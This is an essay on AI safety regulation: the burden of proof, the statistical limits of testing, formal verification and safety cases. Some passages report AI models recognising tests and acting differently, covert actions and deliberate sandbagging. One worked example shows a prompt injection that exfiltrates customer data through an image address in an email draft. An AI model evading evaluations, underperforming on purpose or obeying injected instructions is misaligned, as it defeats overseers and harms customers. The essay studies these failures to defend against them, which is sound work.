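But a developer may know little about how customers use its model, as in the earlier example of a hospital's drug pumps. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute) that a developer can't take responsibility for the risks of each deployment. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) draws on safety engineering to argue that safety is a property of the whole system and never of a single component. A developer could show that its model rarely misreads a number, but only the hospital can show that a nurse would catch the mistake.

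Singhal also finds that the leading developers now set their own capability thresholds and decide what safeguards are sufficient. Meta, for example, has committed to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but Meta judges what is acceptable. This commitment meets only half of the argument's conclusion above, because the conclusion also requires a regulator to set the level.

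Another objection is that a strict rule might slow a careful developer and let a careless one take the lead. Suppose the careful developer has an 80% chance of leading, and the leader causes a disaster with probability 1% if it is careful and 5% if it is careless. The total risk is 1.8%. If only the careful developer obeys the rule, and this halves its risk but cuts its chance of leading to 50%, the total risk rises to 2.75%. If both developers obey the rule, and this halves both risks without changing their chances of leading, the total falls to 0.9%.

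Voluntary promises are the most vulnerable to this problem. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* reports that the assurances American AI companies gave the Biden administration in 2023 "largely melted away", especially after the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a rival model in early 2025. A binding rule is less vulnerable, particularly if it covers everything sold in a country, wherever it was made. But it can't stop a foreign laboratory from training a model or publishing the weights.

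### The conclusion: should developers have to pass a gate?

Someone could accept all three premises and still think a gate is the wrong place to put most of the effort. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They want a broad set of defences centred on resilience, which is society's capacity to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They call resilience "the most neglected component today".

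In their earlier essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that controls applied before deployment suit AI poorly because its risks are hard to establish in advance. Restricting dangerous materials and equipment helps against terrorists whether they get advice from an AI model, a website or a textbook. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour early-warning systems and compulsory reporting of harmful incidents.

They also argue that a government can't legitimately restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Estimates of catastrophic AI risk, they say, are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude, so the regulator bears a burden of proof. This is a serious point, but the people a dangerous system could harm haven't accepted the developer's beliefs about its safety either.

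AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the assumptions behind this approach, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its speed of progress is strictly limited. The disagreement matters because a society can't build defences against dangers that arrive faster than it can act. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that some of their measures, such as encouraging open releases, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

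Most of the other measures they recommend could be used alongside a gate. They would require developers of high-stakes systems to be transparent, which already places part of the burden of production on developers. Better defences also reduce the loss from a bad admission, which justifies a more lenient standard.

### What happened with chemicals

The US and the EU have placed the burden of proof for industrial chemicals differently, and the results show how each approach works in practice.

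The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 left about 62,000 existing chemicals on the market without review. To restrict one, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to show that it posed an unreasonable risk. But the EPA usually couldn't order a company to test a chemical unless the agency already had evidence of risk or widespread exposure. A company had to give notice before making a new chemical but didn't have to test it first. In 2005, the Government Accountability Office reported that only about 15% of these notices included health or safety test data. The EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the older chemicals and had restricted five.

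Asbestos was one of the five. The EPA spent ten years building its case and in 1989 banned almost all asbestos products. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a federal appeals court struck down most of the ban, although nobody seriously doubted that asbestos caused cancer. The court held that the EPA had not shown a ban to be the least burdensome way to provide adequate protection. It also faulted the agency for neglecting the dangers of substitutes, since brakes made without asbestos might work less well and cause fatal crashes. That was a fair point, similar to Sunstein's. But the EPA did not complete another ban on an existing chemical under the same power before Congress changed the law in 2016.

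The "no data, no market" rule in the EU's REACH law, in force since 2007, applies to any company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a chemical a year. Larger quantities require more data. By 2018, the last deadline for older chemicals, companies had registered more than 20,000 substances. The registrations provided far more information than the American law had produced, though much of it was poor. When the EU's chemicals agency examined a sample of dossiers in depth in 2018, about three-quarters lacked important safety information. The share across all dossiers was probably lower, because the agency concentrates on substances that worry it, but the chemicals with incomplete dossiers were already on sale.

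REACH moved the burden of production to companies but left much of the burden of persuasion with the authorities. They must generally still show that a registered chemical poses an unacceptable risk before they can restrict it.

The 2016 American reform changed both burdens, but mostly for new chemicals. The EPA must now make a finding about each new chemical before anyone can manufacture it. The agency can also order tests more easily, and it no longer has to choose the least burdensome restriction. For chemicals already on sale, it must still show that the risk is unreasonable. In 2024, 33 years after losing in court, it issued a ban on chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still imported into the US.

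| Law | New chemical, no evidence | Chemical already on sale, no evidence |
|---|---|---|
| US law of 1976 | Allowed unless the EPA acts in time | Stays |
| US law since 2016 | Kept out until the EPA makes a finding | Stays while the EPA evaluates it |
| REACH | Kept out until registered | Had to be registered by a deadline |

The American experience is strong evidence against leaving the whole burden with a regulator that lacks the data. The European experience suggests that requiring documents does not ensure that they are any good. Both problems would probably be harder with AI, because a chemical does not change from year to year and laboratories have standard tests for many of its effects. If companies filed poor dossiers even for chemicals, an AI regulator should expect worse unless it has enough staff to read what it receives and the power to refuse it.

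### Which premises hold for which components

The premise about knowledge holds for almost every component if the developer has to answer only for the component itself. Even the author of a small tool knows better than its users what data the tool collects and where it sends them. This supports giving developers the burden of production in general, though a page of facts may be enough for a small tool. The integrator has to supply the evidence about how the component is used.

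The premise about detection holds for capable models and for agents that act on their own. It is weaker for a simple tool whose code the integrator can read and test. The premise about severe harm holds for far fewer components, mainly the most capable models, their weights, and agents that control something critical. The argument supports making the developer also carry the burden of persuasion, with a strict limit on risk, only for these components.

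A regulator still needs a way to identify high-risk components without first requiring the evidence that only those components should have to supply. The 1976 American law required such evidence first. REACH avoids this problem by using tonnage, which is easy to measure, and the EU's AI Act similarly uses the amount of computation in training. Neither is a good measure of danger. A small model that controls drug pumps would fall below any computing threshold, so the regulator also has to consider which systems a component can reach.

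## What counts as sufficient evidence of safety

A rule that developers must prove safety still leaves open what they have to prove. "The coding agent is safe" could mean that nobody has seen it fail or that it cannot fail, and good evidence for the first is nowhere near enough for the second. Safety claims can be ranked roughly by strength:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Nobody saw a failure | A complete record of the trials, and a definition of failure written beforehand |
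| The failure rate is below x under test conditions | Enough independent trials, and a reliable way to spot failures |
| The failure rate will stay below x in use | Reasons to think that use will resemble the tests and that the component will behave the same way in both |
| The failure cannot happen | A proof or a barrier that rules it out |

The outside tester's report on the coding agent doesn't support even the weakest claim, because the agent edited files outside its folder in three of 200 tasks. If all three were real failures, the firm can be 95% confident only that the failure rate under those conditions is below about 4%. A developer with a cleaner report has usually established the first or second claim but not the third, which its customers need.

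### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a component fails in a fraction p of tasks. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this result the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, n trials would produce no failures less than one time in 20. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

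Ten thousand clean tests therefore give an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate. If the component then performs a million tasks a day, it could still fail up to 300 times a day, though the true number may be zero.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, applied the same formula to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, running day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years. Self-driving cars will sometimes kill people, though, and estimating a death rate of this size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so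 a few million miles would be enough to give useful evidence about injury rates.

On a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones called Kalra and Paddock's 400-year figure "just silly", because 100,000 cars driven for an hour on 250 days a year would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to justify letting the cars operate on a mass scale in the first place. The same problem arises with a new AI model, because a month of public use may produce far more evidence than the developer's tests did, but only after the model has been admitted.

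Trials of AI components are often much cheaper than miles of driving, and a firm might run an agent on 300,000 simulated tasks in a week. If it saw no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would fall to 1 in 100,000, provided that the trials were independent and the firm could recognise every failure, but often neither condition holds. If the tasks are variations on 100 templates, and the agent tends to fail on all the variations of a template or none, the evidence is closer to that from 100 trials, which gives a bound of 3%. If an automated grader overlooks half of the failures, the bound doubles. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) analyses how correlation affects such claims and finds that failures in a row call for even more testing.

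Fixing a fault also weakens the evidence from earlier trials, because they tested a slightly different component. The repair may have introduced a new fault, and the main way to find out is to run the repaired component for a long time again.

### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

In their classic paper *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered the requirement that critical systems on airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. On their analysis, an observer who knows only that a program has run for some length of time without failing should think there is a 50% chance that it will run for at least that long again. The observer would therefore have to watch the program run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before giving even odds that it would run for another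 billion.

Debugging tends to bring diminishing gains in reliability. In one military-style command and control system, testers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

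*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports that fairly high prior confidence in a self-driving car could reduce the test mileage to something feasible, but that confidence needs evidence of its own. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but is prepared to test for only a thousand. That person must essentially believe the million-hour figure before the test begins.

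A developer might justify its confidence by pointing to earlier products. If a method has succeeded n times out of n and there is no other evidence, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next product still has about an 8% chance of falling short. This estimate assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between programs. An AI developer whose last ten models caused no disaster has even weaker evidence if the eleventh can do things the others couldn't.

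Adding a second component as a check also helps less than one might expect. If two models each miss 1% of dangerous commands and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one dangerous command in 10,000. But in experiments, programs written by separate teams failed together more often than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Two AI models trained on much the same text may well have even more failures in common.

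### When a passed test proves little

The calculations so far assume that a component behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. This assumption is usually fair for ordinary software but much worse for capable AI models. Even ordinary software sometimes violates it, as when Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during the tests.

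The earlier component has a 2% chance of being harmful, and the integrator should admit it only if that chance is below 1%. Suppose safe components always pass a test, while harmful ones detect the test and pass 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 such components, all 980 safe ones and 18 of the 20 harmful ones pass. A component that passes still has a 1.8% chance of being harmful, so the integrator should refuse it, as it would have without the test.

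Running more tests may not help. If a harmful model had an independent 90% chance of passing each of ten tests, passing all ten would lower the probability that a model is harmful to 0.7%. But a model that recognises one test will probably recognise others like it. If the same harmful models pass every test, the probability stays at 1.8% from the first test to the tenth.

Models were already fairly good at recognising tests in 2025. That year Joe Needham and colleagues showed several models a mixture of test material and records of real use, and asked which was which. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the testing report published with the model, that the model voiced a suspicion of being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. Newer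 models are probably better at spotting tests, and a model can also recognise a test without mentioning it.

A model that behaves well when it recognises a test might have behaved well anyway, so recognition weakens the evidence from the test only if it changes the model's behaviour. There is some evidence that it does. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, worked with OpenAI in 2025 to train models not to act covertly against their instructions. In tests of OpenAI's o3 model, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also reasoned more often about being tested, and the researchers found that such reasoning reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests.

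Tests for dangerous abilities can also mislead because a low score may only mean that the testers failed to get the model's best performance, a problem called under-elicitation. An agent that completes an attack in 2% of attempts will usually look incapable to a tester who tries five times, but a criminal who makes 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Better instructions or tools can raise the success rate further after the test.

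A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. In a 2025 exercise by the UK AI Security Institute, one team trained five models, some of them to hide their abilities under certain conditions, and a second team couldn't reliably tell which ones. Testers therefore can't assume they would notice sandbagging. The exercise doesn't show how often models sandbag on their own, because the ones that did so had been trained to.

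These results matter most for an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it cannot cause the harm. Such an argument needs a margin between the best performance the testers obtained and the dangerous level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recommends safety margins for a related reason, that dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly.

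Even an honest, fully elicited test can mislead if the component's work later changes. Suppose the coding agent fails on 0.01% of ordinary tasks and on 2% of tasks that include text written by an attacker. If one test task in 1,000 includes such text, the overall failure rate in testing is about 0.012%. If the firm then lets the agent read incoming email, and one task in 20 includes such text, the failure rate rises to about 0.11%, about nine times the rate in testing, although the agent has not changed.

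Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. They made this point about operating systems, whose reliability differs greatly from one site to another. Strigini accepts that the assumption of unchanged conditions is normally wrong, but still thinks the calculation based on it is worth doing. If a developer's evidence would be too weak even if conditions never changed, there is no need to argue about how they might change.

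### Red teams, model internals and records of use

Because ordinary tests have these limits, decision-makers also rely on other evidence, such as red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a component fail. Red-teaming is good at finding failures that random trials would miss. In a public competition in 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts to trick 22 AI agents into breaking their rules, and more than 60,000 (about 3%) succeeded. Even a low success rate matters, because an attacker needs only one trick that works and can reuse it. The rule of three is of little use here because attackers don't choose their inputs at random.

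A red team's failure to find flaws is harder to interpret. The component may be robust, or the team may have lacked skill or time. Testing the team on components with known flaws can help distinguish these cases. If it finds nine out of ten, its failure to find any in the new component is some evidence of safety, although known flaws may be easier to find than unknown ones. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) did something similar with four ways of using language models to find software faults. It tried them on past bugs as well as in searches for new ones, and the simplest methods worked best.

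Interpretability research examines a model's internal workings, so in principle it could expose a model that behaves well only during tests. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies, reports doubts among its expert reviewers about relying on this work, because "detection is not prevention". That objection is fair for a model already in use, but it is weaker at admission, when a firm that detects a problem can refuse the model. The bigger difficulty is that finding nothing suspicious is weak evidence of safety until someone knows how often the method misses problems.

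Incident records come from real use, so most of the worry about artificial tests doesn't apply to them. But they exist only after a component has been admitted, they leave out whatever nobody noticed or reported, and they describe a particular version. A good record can also end abruptly. Littlewood and Strigini mention the telephone switches of the American Bell system, which reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

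Replication by an outside team guards against a developer's mistakes and its temptation to stop testing when the results look good. It is less useful if the outsiders run the developer's tests on tasks the developer chose, because they will miss whatever those tests miss. Many developers don't yet have much checking of any kind. Stelling and colleagues examined the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies, the documents that describe how each plans to manage severe risks, and scored seven of them zero for internal audit.

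### What a machine-checked proof covers

All the evidence discussed so far leaves some chance of failure. A mathematical proof can do better, at least when the failure is precisely stated and the program is precisely described. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems yet existed. Proofs were also very expensive. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes the best-known success, an operating system core called seL4. It has about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took experts years.

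AI has reduced the work needed to prove security properties of software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents proofs of such properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's Claude model wrote the proofs in a project with the company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

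Anthropic started with existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any make it crash. Each test exercises the library through a particular entry point. Anthropic turned the expected result of each test into a mathematical statement that the compiled program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input under 64 megabytes. Claude then wrote a proof, and a checking program called Rocq verified every step.

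Testing could not cover every input of that size, and the proofs caught problems it had missed. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs in the process. One bug, in libexpat, let certain inputs make the program write past the end of its memory buffer.

An integrator that wants to rely on one of these proofs still has to check what it covers. The project covered 239 entry points, and a product may use a library through a different one. The proofs apply to programs compiled for RISC-V processors and running alone in a single thread on a simplified model of Linux. OpenNET lists multithreading, dynamically linked code and misbehaving hardware among the remaining risks. Leip (2026) notes in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*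 that x86 processors are much more widely used than RISC-V and harder to model. His company has since published a proof for an x86 program. If Claude had to repair a library before proving it safe, the proof covers the repaired version, not any earlier copy the integrator may have.

The proofs also don't cover faults that cause no crash or similar error. A payment library that adds a customer's refund to the wrong account, for example, might run on every input without crashing. Anthropic calls these faults logic bugs, and its work on finding them starts from the fact that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

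Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that we can accept a safety proof from an AI model whose own safety is in question, because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it and is small enough for people to verify. This seems right about the proof, but it doesn't ensure that the statement being proved is the intended one. Tolmach and Klaus give an example in which an AI system had to translate a deliberately false piece of algebra, "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51" (the right answer is 45), into formal language. The system added the assumption that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the premise is impossible, and anything can be proved from an impossible premise, including 51. In another study they cite, 89.5% of an AI agent's formal statements compiled, but only 60.5% meant what they were supposed to mean.

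Someone therefore has to read the specification, which is much shorter than the proof. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging protocol. The 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people must trust. That is 0.4% of the length, though still a lot to read. These proofs cover properties such as secrecy and authentication, so the October proofs are narrow because of what someone chose to specify, not because of a limit of the method.

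In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) warns that formally verified systems can have bugs even when their specifications are good, and that people use "verified" to mean many different things. It is unclear how often such bugs occur. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a follow-up to their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

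None of these proofs is about the behaviour of an AI model. A library has a definite job that can be specified formally, but nobody can write a formal specification of "gives no dangerous advice". A firm can often prove something about the software around a model, though. For the coding agent, it could prove that the permission system never lets a program write outside the assigned folder. The firm would then not need to know, for this particular failure, whether the agent recognises tests or what it is trying to do. The agent could still write bad code inside the folder.

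### Matching the evidence to the harm

How much evidence is enough depends on what a failure would cost. Suppose each task the coding agent completes is worth $2 to the firm. The table shows the failure rate at which the agent stops being worthwhile, and how many failure-free trials it takes to show with 95% confidence that the real rate is lower.

| Cost of one failure | Break-even failure rate | Clean trials needed |
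|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| $2 million | 1 in a million | 3 million |
| $2 billion | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

If the worst likely failure would cost a firm $20,000, ordinary testing and some monitoring should be enough. At $2 million, the firm needs a very large automated test, and small differences between the test and real use start to matter more than the number of trials. At $2 billion, testing alone can't provide enough evidence. The firm would need a barrier or a proof that rules out the failure, or several kinds of evidence that are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason.

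To apply a scale like this, someone has to state how much risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Without a stated limit, a company in effect decides what risk is acceptable when it chooses its safeguards, and outsiders can't easily tell if it later accepts more risk. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 report found that frameworks had become more complete but still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds.

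Littlewood and Strigini report that some experienced engineers they respect consider it infeasible to put probabilities on design faults, and think that demanding them wastes money and encourages self-delusion. Their worry is reasonable, since a developer required to produce a figure of "1 in a million" will probably find a way to produce it. But these engineers also want better practices, and to argue that one practice is better than another, they have to argue that it makes accidents less likely. A rough range with the reasons for it is probably more useful than a precise figure or no figure at all.

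Sometimes no available evidence could meet the standard, and safety rules have not always been open about this. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, yet acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to show that way. Littlewood and Strigini thought the aviation rules of the early 1990s required a tiny failure probability but accepted an insufficient method because nobody could demonstrate it. Twenty years later, they found that reliability requirements were getting stricter without matching progress in ways to check them. For example, the protection system for a proposed British nuclear reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for an earlier plant, Sizewell B.

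An integrator in this position should first try to reduce the possible loss. If the coding agent could do $2 million of damage only because it has the password to the live customer database, taking away the password might move it to the first row of the table. The integrator would then need 30,000 clean trials instead of 3 million, but would give up any work the agent could have done with the database.

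If the loss can't be reduced, Littlewood and Strigini see three honest options. The decision-maker can keep the system out, admit it while acknowledging that confidence in its safety is limited, or set a less strict requirement, at least at first. They regard the last as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and think technical evidence shouldn't be overstated to justify it. Under default-deny, the component stays out until someone makes that decision, and the wait may be long for a model that could help cause a catastrophe. A government unwilling to wait can accept a higher risk, but it should publish the new limit and explain why the people exposed to the risk should accept it.

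## How a safety case is built and how it fails

A decision-maker who receives test logs, a security review and a few pages of assurances still has to work out whether together they justify admitting the component. Whoever writes a safety case has to make that argument explicitly. They state a claim, break it into smaller claims that would establish it, and attach evidence to each, so that a reader who disagrees can point to the step that fails. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, assume that a system is unsafe unless someone argues convincingly that it is safe. A rule that requires a safety case therefore puts both the burden of production and the burden of persuasion on whoever wants the system admitted.

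The claim has to be about an outcome, so a developer that followed a standard or ran the best available tests still has to explain why doing so makes the system safe enough.

### Building a case for an email assistant

Suppose an electricity company wants a model to draft replies to its customers. The model can read incoming messages and customer records, but it has no permission to send email. An employee reads each draft and decides whether to send it. The main danger is a leak of a customer's personal data to someone who shouldn't have it.

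The company's top-level claim is that the assistant will cause no more than 0.5 leaks on average over the next six months, or one a year, because "the assistant is safe" is too vague to be useful. A manager has to choose that limit and defend it. For a frontier model, Buhl and colleagues use as an example a limit of a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.

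The author then describes the system and its environment. This case covers one version of the model, its permissions, the mail program, the employees who check the drafts, and about 50,000 replies. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) shows why such details matter, using the claim that an insulin pump is "adequately safe for routine use". Hawkins attaches a document to each part of the claim to specify which pump it covers, how much risk is adequate, and what use is routine. A hospital that uses the pump in some other way can't rely on the case.

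A case also needs a period of validity. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) call this the deployment window and expect regulators to reassess the system before extending the window. Some events should end the period early. Buhl and colleagues' example allows for a year of improvements in prompting and supporting software, and for a certain amount of extra training. If the model exceeds either allowance, the developer must write a new case.

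Next come the sub-claims and their evidence:

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The assistant can't send email | The mail server refused every attempt from its account |
| At most 1 draft in 5,000 contains another customer's data | No such draft in 15,000 tests |
| Employees stop about 97% of those drafts | They caught 194 of 200 planted errors |

There should be at most ten bad drafts in 50,000 replies. Employees would miss 3% of them, which gives at most 0.3 leaks, below the limit of 0.5.

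The table doesn't explain why these three sub-claims are enough. The company reasons that data can get out only if the assistant sends an email itself or an employee sends a bad draft. In the Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) notation, this reasoning has its own place in the diagram. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a particular object, and evidence as something that establishes facts people can trust. An argument is the rule that connects the evidence and sub-claims to the claim above them.

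Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) produces a similar tree with different names. Claims are "goals", the approach to supporting a goal is a "strategy", and references to evidence are "solutions". GSN also has a separate symbol for context, so each of the pump's three documents would appear in its own box beside the goal.

### Three defeaters and a residual doubt

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt some part of the case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* notes that answering a defeater may require new claims or evidence, and that some defeaters turn out not to apply.

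The first defeater attacks the argument. A criminal sends the company an email with hidden instructions telling the model to look up a customer and put an image in its draft, with the customer's data in the image's web address. When the employee opens the draft, the mail program fetches the image from the criminal's server, which sends the criminal the data. Nobody has sent the draft, so all three sub-claims can be true even though the data has leaked. To repair the case, the company sets the mail program to show drafts as plain text. It also adds a fourth sub-claim, that opening a draft sends nothing out, and supports it with a record of network traffic captured while employees opened drafts containing such images.

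The second defeater is a flaw in the evidence. During the trial, employees knew about the planted errors and read only ten drafts an hour, compared with 60 on a normal day. The company repeats the trial on normal days without telling them, and they catch only 160 of 200 planted errors, or 80%. The expected number of leaks rises from 0.3 to 2, four times the limit. Better wording can't fix this, so the company has to change the system. It adds a filter that blocks any draft mentioning an account other than the recipient's. In tests the filter stops 90% of bad drafts, which leaves at most one for the employees to catch. If they stop 80% of those, the expected number of leaks is 0.2.

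The third defeater is that the model's developer may update the model in March without changing its name, so the 15,000 test drafts would have come from a different model. Lee and colleagues list updates outside the system owner's control as one reason AI is hard to fit into traditional safety cases. The company could pay for a fixed version and agree that the case lapses if the version changes. If it lapsed, employees would write their own replies until someone had repeated the tests.

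One remaining doubt is that the filter may miss the same drafts that people miss, such as one that confuses two customers with similar names and mentions no account number. The company stays within its limit only if employees stop at least half of the drafts that get past the filter, and it has no direct evidence that they do. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the author must refute or mitigate a defeater such as this one, or restate it as a residual risk that someone has to accept before deployment. Here a manager might reasonably accept the risk for six months, because a single leak would be bad but not disastrous. The safety case should record who accepted it and why.

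### Four kinds of argument for more dangerous systems

Clymer and colleagues focus on catastrophes, which they define as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths. Their method begins much as the email case did. The developer describes the system, lists unacceptable outcomes, justifies its assumptions about the setting, and divides the system into parts. The developer then assesses what each part could do alone, and after that what the parts could do together. This last step would matter even for the electricity company if it later admitted a scheduling agent that could read drafts and send email.

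Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments a developer can make into four kinds.

In an inability argument, the developer argues that the system couldn't cause the harm in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. A red team first works out how someone might use the system to cause the harm. It then designs "proxy" tasks that are easy enough that a system that fails them couldn't carry out the plan. The developer must show that the system fails these tasks even after training aimed at them, and that it will keep failing them throughout the deployment window. The developer must also show that the red team is about as good as real attackers at finding a plan. This may be the hardest part, because attackers can combine the system with software that the red team never thought of.

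A control argument is that the measures around the system will prevent the harm even if the system is capable of causing it, as in the email case.

A trustworthiness argument is that the system could cause the harm but won't, because it reliably behaves as its developer intends. The evidence is good behaviour in a wide range of reliable tests, plus reasons to expect the same behaviour in use. Clymer and colleagues identify two main threats to this argument. Conditions in use may differ from those in the tests, and some inputs that cause terrible behaviour may be too rare to appear in testing but common enough to appear in use.

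Clymer and colleagues suggest two ways to answer these threats. The developer could argue that the system would cause a catastrophe only if it were deliberately behaving well while waiting for an opportunity, and then show that this is unlikely. Or the developer could argue that the system internally represents whether its actions are harmful, and show that it represents them as harmless. In 2024, they thought either approach would probably need fundamental research advances.

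A deference argument relies on AI advisers that judge the system to be safe. The developer has to show that the advisers' judgements are at least as reliable as those of human decision-makers, which requires a trustworthiness argument about the advisers. Like any second model used as a check, an adviser may share the system's faults.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the four kinds in this order as AI becomes more capable. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) also predicts that inability arguments will eventually fail, and that developers will then have to argue that sufficiently advanced systems are trustworthy. The evidence would then become harder to get just as the possible harm grew. Clymer and colleagues rated 16 example arguments for practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful systems, and none got full marks on all three.

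### What Assurance 2.0 adds

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed a stricter method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), after seeing traditional cases struggle with systems that depend on machine learning, such as self-driving cars. They want the reasoning to be deductive wherever possible, so that if the sub-claims are true, the claim above them must be true. Whoever writes the case has to write down, as a "side claim", any extra assumption this requires. In the email case, the assumption that data can get out in only two ways would have been a side claim. A reviewer who saw it written down would have been more likely to think of the image.

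Assurance 2.0 also requires authors to weigh their evidence. One measure, named after the economist John Maynard Keynes, compares how likely the claim seems before and after the evidence arrives:

weight = log [P(claim given the evidence) / P(claim)]

Suppose the company thinks it 60% likely that employees stop at least half of the drafts the filter misses, and a new trial raises this to 90%. The trial's evidence has a weight of log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.4. Evidence that is equally likely whether the claim is true or false has a weight of zero, however much of it there is. A model's good behaviour in tests it recognises as tests may have a weight close to zero. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* suggests that the weight needed depends on the use, so the measure can't replace a decision about acceptable risk.

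Authors must also search systematically for defeaters and record how they answered each one. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes three perspectives on the finished case: the positive argument, the objections to it and the doubts that remain. The aim is an "indefeasible" case, meaning one where no credible objection remains that would change the decision.

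An author can still cheat by listing objections that are easy to answer. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about these "confidence-inflating" defeaters and proposes a standard record for each one, including its severity, the assumptions behind it and the reason for including or dismissing it. This would help an auditor judge the listed objections, but someone independent still has to look for missing ones.

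### Piper Alpha and the Nimrod

The older industries that use safety cases adopted them partly in response to disasters. On 6 July 1988, the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea was destroyed and 167 people died. After a public inquiry under Lord Cullen, the UK introduced regulations in 1992 that require a safety case for every offshore installation. Operators must show, among other things, that they have reduced major accident risks as far as is reasonably practicable. They had two and a half years to comply, but since the end of November 1995 the regime has been default-deny, because it is illegal to run an installation unless the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has accepted its case.

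The regulator's own early review, HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), was favourable. Managers at 21 companies generally supported the idea of safety cases and said they focused attention on the most important risks, though many found the process too bureaucratic. HSE estimated that compliance would cost the industry £1.2–1.4 billion by the end of 1995.

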